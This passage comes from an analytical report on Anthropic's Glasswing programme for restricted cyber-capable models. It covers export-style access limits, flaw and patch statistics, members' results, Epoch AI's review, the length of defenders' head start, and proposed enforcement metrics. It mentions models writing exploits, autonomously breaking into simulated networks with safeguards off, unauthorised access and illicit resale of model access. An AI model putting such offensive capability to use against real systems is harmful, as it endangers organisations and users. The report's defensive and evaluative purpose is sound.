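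Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same work. With a shared scale, a developer and a rival could discuss such a finding before anyone called the White House. But the scale would not bind the government. Kessler told the House committee that his bureau still had "tools at our disposal" to limit other companies' models.

OpenAI faced a milder form of control when the government asked it to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

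### The effect on members abroad

The order named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but not the older Mythos Preview. Some members, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, could still use the preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. Anthropic had invited the EU agency ENISA to join Glasswing, but ENISA learned in June that it would not get access. It was unclear how Anthropic decided who kept the preview.

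Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access while it was evaluating them. The NSA had pushed for export controls, but parts of it also lost access to Mythos 5. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) cites an official who said the agency's red teams had been using Mythos through Glasswing. The NSA therefore lost a tool for testing its own networks.

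American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for other Glasswing partners, including those abroad. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called Washington's approach volatile but expected many allies to welcome the reversal.

Some of the gap in access remained in September. The British institute did not receive Mythos 5.1 before its release, although comparable American organisations did, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no public reason, so the June order may not have been the cause. ENISA finally received a model that month, but it was the older Mythos 5.

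A member in Europe or Asia cannot fix this with a better contract, because Anthropic has to obey American law whatever it has promised. After the suspension, the University of Surrey published advice that mid-sized countries should negotiate guarantees of access with other governments rather than depend on commercial contracts. A guarantee from Washington would at least come from the government that can cut off access, though a later administration might not honour it.

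## Judging whether a programme has worked

The purpose of a programme is to fix dangerous flaws before attackers find them, so a developer could enforce every term and still fail. Four measures would help to show whether flaws are being fixed in time, but no single organisation has the data for all of them.

| Measure | Data needed | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws fixed | Confirmed flaws, released patches, and how many machines have installed them | Members for their own software, developers and maintainers for open-source code. Nobody has full figures on installation |
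| Length of the head start | The date when attackers could first use an equally good model | The public, for released models. Only the thieves may know about a stolen one |
| Harm from misuse or leakage | Attacks that used the programme's model, and the damage they did | Developers or hosting clouds have the requests, while victims and national agencies know the damage |
| Cost to defenders left outside | Refused applications, waiting times, and attacks that access would have prevented | Developers know about the applications. Nobody can observe the prevented attacks |

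The number of flaws found is easy to publish but says little by itself. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it.

### Glasswing's flaws, from discovery to patch

On 22 May, six weeks after the launch, Anthropic announced that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic repeated the figure on 2 June. It did not describe any outside check of that total or say how many of the flaws the partners had fixed.

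Anthropic published much more about its own search of open-source software. Mythos Preview scanned more than 1,000 projects and found 23,019 possible flaws, of which it rated 6,202 high or critical. Six outside security firms, and Anthropic in a few cases, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating. By then Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

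Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 reports and estimated that it had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. This assumes that the unchecked reports resemble the checked ones. If the reviewers started with the most convincing reports, the real number is lower.

Anthropic also keeps a public dashboard of flaws of every severity. Coopersmith (2026) posted the May totals to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) last updated the totals in November.

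| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws that Anthropic knows maintainers have patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The dashboard includes flaws that other Claude models found, and it leaves out the private code of companies like Microsoft and Cisco. The best public record of Glasswing therefore mostly describes Anthropic's work rather than the members' work.

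By November, the outside firms had judged 94.2% of the flaws they reviewed to be real. But according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), this figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the faulty code.

Severity is even less certain. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Maintainers may be reluctant to call their own mistakes critical, but they usually have better information than a model about how people use their software.

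### Why checking and patching became the bottleneck

One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, a code library that billions of devices use for encrypted connections. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that forges certificates, the digital documents that prove a website's identity. An attacker could have used it to run a fake bank site that looked genuine.

People have to confirm and report a flaw like this, check whether someone has already fixed it, and design a patch that doesn't break the software. The wolfSSL maintainers have released their patch, but an affected device remains exposed until its maker or owner installs it.

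Mythos made finding flaws much cheaper, and Anthropic can find more by running more copies of the model. The later steps depend on people who understand the code, many of them volunteers. Maintainers were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported by November, 3,225 went to maintainers without being checked by the outside firms, sometimes because the maintainers preferred this. Those maintainers also had to work out which reports were right.

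Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and counted about three patches a day. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the 4,458 remaining reports, even if Anthropic sent no more. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because patches lag behind reports, Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release quietly, and some flaws will never need a patch. Still, a model that was better at finding flaws would mostly add to the backlog.

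Companies can patch flaws faster in code they own, because they don't have to report them to someone else and wait for a reply. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker and publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Their flaws may also have been easier to fix, so the comparison is only rough.

### What members reported

Mozilla described its work in unusual detail in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Of the 271 flaws it fixed in Firefox 150, it rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It also released a dozen of the underlying bug reports early, including one for a 20-year-old flaw, so that other engineers can judge their quality.

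Mozilla's engineers ran many copies of the model at once, each searching a particular file. When a copy found a possible flaw, it had to write and run a test that made the browser malfunction. This removed most false positives before a person saw them. The engineers then discarded duplicates, ranked the rest and wrote fixes. More than 100 people contributed code.

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, but Mythos accounts for only part of the increase. Outsiders reported 41 of the bugs, and Mozilla found roughly 75 with other AI models or older methods. Mozilla had also built its search system before it received Mythos, using the public model Claude Opus 4.6, and had kept improving the system.

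Mozilla rates a flaw "high" if ordinary browsing could trigger it, even if nobody has a working attack. Firefox has several layers of defence, so an attacker usually has to combine flaws. Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits to find out which flaws an attacker could use, because it would rather spend the time fixing them.

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Its team considered the model's false positive rate better than human testers'. These figures come from Anthropic's May announcement, which doesn't give the number of bugs Cloudflare had fixed.

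The model did much less for curl, a widely used library for transferring data. According to Garrity, Mythos reported five flaws to curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability of low severity. Other AI tools had already searched curl thoroughly, so there may have been little left to find.

### Epoch AI's review

Anthropic had advertised two of Mythos Preview's abilities together, finding flaws and writing exploits. In June, the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and assessed them separately. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concluded that the model was a major advance in writing exploits, but that its practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear.

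For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and plotted models' scores over time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The best models had nearly mastered every suitable test of finding flaws, so Epoch AI looked at public records from 21 large organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Oracle. The number of serious vulnerabilities in these records exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. In June, which Epoch AI added later, it was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. But Anthropic's credits had also made searching cheaper for members, and many companies had started looking harder. A company that searches ten times as much code with a slightly better model will find many more flaws, which will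 make the model look better than it is.

Epoch AI thought the model's main advantages in this work were that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws mattered. Both are valuable when checking reports is the bottleneck. If 1,000 reports contain 100 false alarms instead of 500, reviewers waste far less time.

The review supports restricting Mythos more clearly than it supports the claim that members needed it to find their flaws. Mythos was furthest ahead on exploits, which are what attackers most want. Members might have found some of the flaws anyway if they had spent their credits on Anthropic's public models. A fair test would search the same code with Mythos and a public model on equal budgets, then count the confirmed flaws.

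### How long the head start lasted

The head start began on 7 April for most of Glasswing's first members and a few weeks earlier for some. Its length depends on which event is counted as its end.

| Event taken as the end | Date | Time since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders get into Mythos Preview without permission | 7 April | None |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows similar abilities | April | About three weeks at most |
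| Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, with filters | 9 June | 9 weeks |
| OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 21 weeks |
| An open-weight model matches Mythos Preview | August to November, if the usual delay held | 4 to 7 months |
| Britain's AI Security Institute publishes its tests of Astra | 1 December | 34 weeks |

The shortest estimate based on a competitor's model uses GPT-5.5. It was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, the same as an early version of Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six, and Epoch AI says that members received this newer version. In April, GPT-5.5 was therefore close to the model members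 had but did not quite match it.

Fable 5's release ended members' head start only for an attacker who could get past its filters.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 59% success rate on CyScenarioBench, the security firm's test of complete attacks. Epoch AI lists earlier scores on the same benchmark of 29.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5, although the scoring may have changed since then. On this evidence, OpenAI caught up about three months after Anthropic forecast in June that doing so would take six to twelve months.

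In April, Mythos Preview was the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network. By December, OpenAI's models had broken into a much harder one, a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberate way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

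OpenAI's safeguards were off during these tests. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error helped the model. The institute didn't report a result for Mythos on this network, so the test can't show exactly when OpenAI caught up. 1 December is only the publication date, and GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for three months by then.

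For a hospital worried about ordinary criminals, open-weight models matter most, because anyone can run them without the developer's filters. In July, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones. Counting from April, they would have caught up with Mythos between August and November. But the institute warned that its measurement didn't predict whether open models would repeat a jump as large as Mythos's, so the hospital's head start may have lasted longer.

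The most useful single estimate of members' head start is probably about five months, from Glasswing's launch to Astra's release. This is the time until another company had a clearly comparable model, and criminals may not have been able to use one freely by then. The roughly 150 organisations that Anthropic added on 2 June had only about three months by the same measure, and only a week before Fable came out.

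Five months is a short time for repairing software. Anthropic reported that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and developers customarily allow another 45 days for people to install the patch before publishing details. Those 59 days left members four days to find, check and report a flaw before Fable's release, or 90 days if the deadline is Astra's release. The two-week average also excludes flaws not yet patched, which are probably the harder ones.

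### Harm, and the cost to people outside

The evidence on harm changed during the autumn. In September, Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers were releasing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin wrote in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that the agency pointed to cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to commercial ones.

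The agency added that none of the weaknesses used in these attacks were new. This suggests that attackers weren't using a stolen Mythos to find zero-days, though it doesn't rule out less ambitious misuse. It also shows that programmes like Glasswing can find thousands of unknown flaws and still do little for a hospital that hasn't fixed the known ones.

A developer could search its records for requests that match a known attack, if the victim shared enough detail and the records still existed. Identifying where the resellers get their access would be harder. A reseller might use stolen logins, ordinary accounts or a member's access, and the public reports don't show which.

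A low number of attacks would not prove that a programme had worked. Criminals may not have had a good enough model yet, or victims may not have noticed the attacks.

The harm to outsiders is the hardest of the four to measure. Anthropic could get some evidence by comparing the organisations it admitted in April with those it added in June. If companies in the first group had fixed a much larger number of serious flaws by the end of May than similar companies in the second, the difference would be a rough measure of what the second group lost by waiting. The comparison would be imperfect, because Anthropic didn't choose the groups at random.

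Some of the work falls on people who never wanted to join the programme. Volunteer maintainers have to answer the reports, and small organisations have to install the patches. The Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Those patches make Linux safer, but a hospital with one technician may struggle to install them all promptly.

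### Publicity or protection

The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks journalists believed Anthropic too quickly. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. He also complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details. An expert quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* similarly complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model or see how much people had helped it.

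Members were far more enthusiastic. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively", as quoted in TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026). Supporters of the programme can also point to independent testing by the AI Security Institute, whose *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found the model a step up from its predecessors.

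Anthropic also had a good reason to withhold details in May, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. For open-source flaws, Anthropic lets outsiders check some of its claims later. It publishes a fingerprint of each report in a public ledger, then releases the report once the maintainers have had time to fix the flaw. Anyone can recompute the fingerprint to confirm that the report hasn't changed since Anthropic listed it. But a matching fingerprint doesn't prove that the flaw is real or serious.

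The ledger has also had problems. Around the end of August, Garrity counted 202 fixed flaws in it, while the dashboard showed 421. In an earlier review, VulnCheck found that maintainers had patched some flaws before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic had withdrawn many entries, which Garrity took as a reason to doubt its confirmation rate. But Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the report, so not every withdrawn entry was wrong. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals after finding duplicates.

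Schneier's complaint about patches was fair in May and still largely holds for open-source software, though not for Firefox. Glasswing was good publicity, but Mozilla's 271 repairs make it hard to argue that it was only that. The claim of more than 10,000 serious flaws still mostly can't be verified, because it depends on what companies found in their own code.

The programme also favoured large firms, and wider access wouldn't entirely fix that. Mozilla could assign over 100 people to work on the flaws, while a volunteer with the same model has no such staff. Money for reviewers and maintainers might therefore help small defenders more than another round of model credits.

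### Figures that would show enforcement

Anthropic publishes detailed numbers about flaws but very little about how members behave. Outsiders could judge a programme's enforcement much better if developers regularly published these figures:

- **Members in each tier, and how many of them build competing models.** Anthropic and Google have given rough totals for their programmes, without this breakdown.
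- **The share of members' use that the developer can examine itself.** The rest would show how much depends on hosting clouds, on members' own records, or on nothing at all. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish it.
- **Alerts, human reviews and confirmed breaches.** Developers should also have testers send forbidden requests through a willing member's account and report how many the monitoring missed. Anthropic has published test results for Fable's public filters, but apparently not for its monitoring of members.
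- **Warnings, suspensions and removals, with the time each breach went unnoticed.** There appears to be no regular public count. A separate total for rival members would show whether developers ever act against them.
- **Applications received and refused, and actual waiting times.** Anthropic publishes target times for its two lower tiers, but not how often it meets them.
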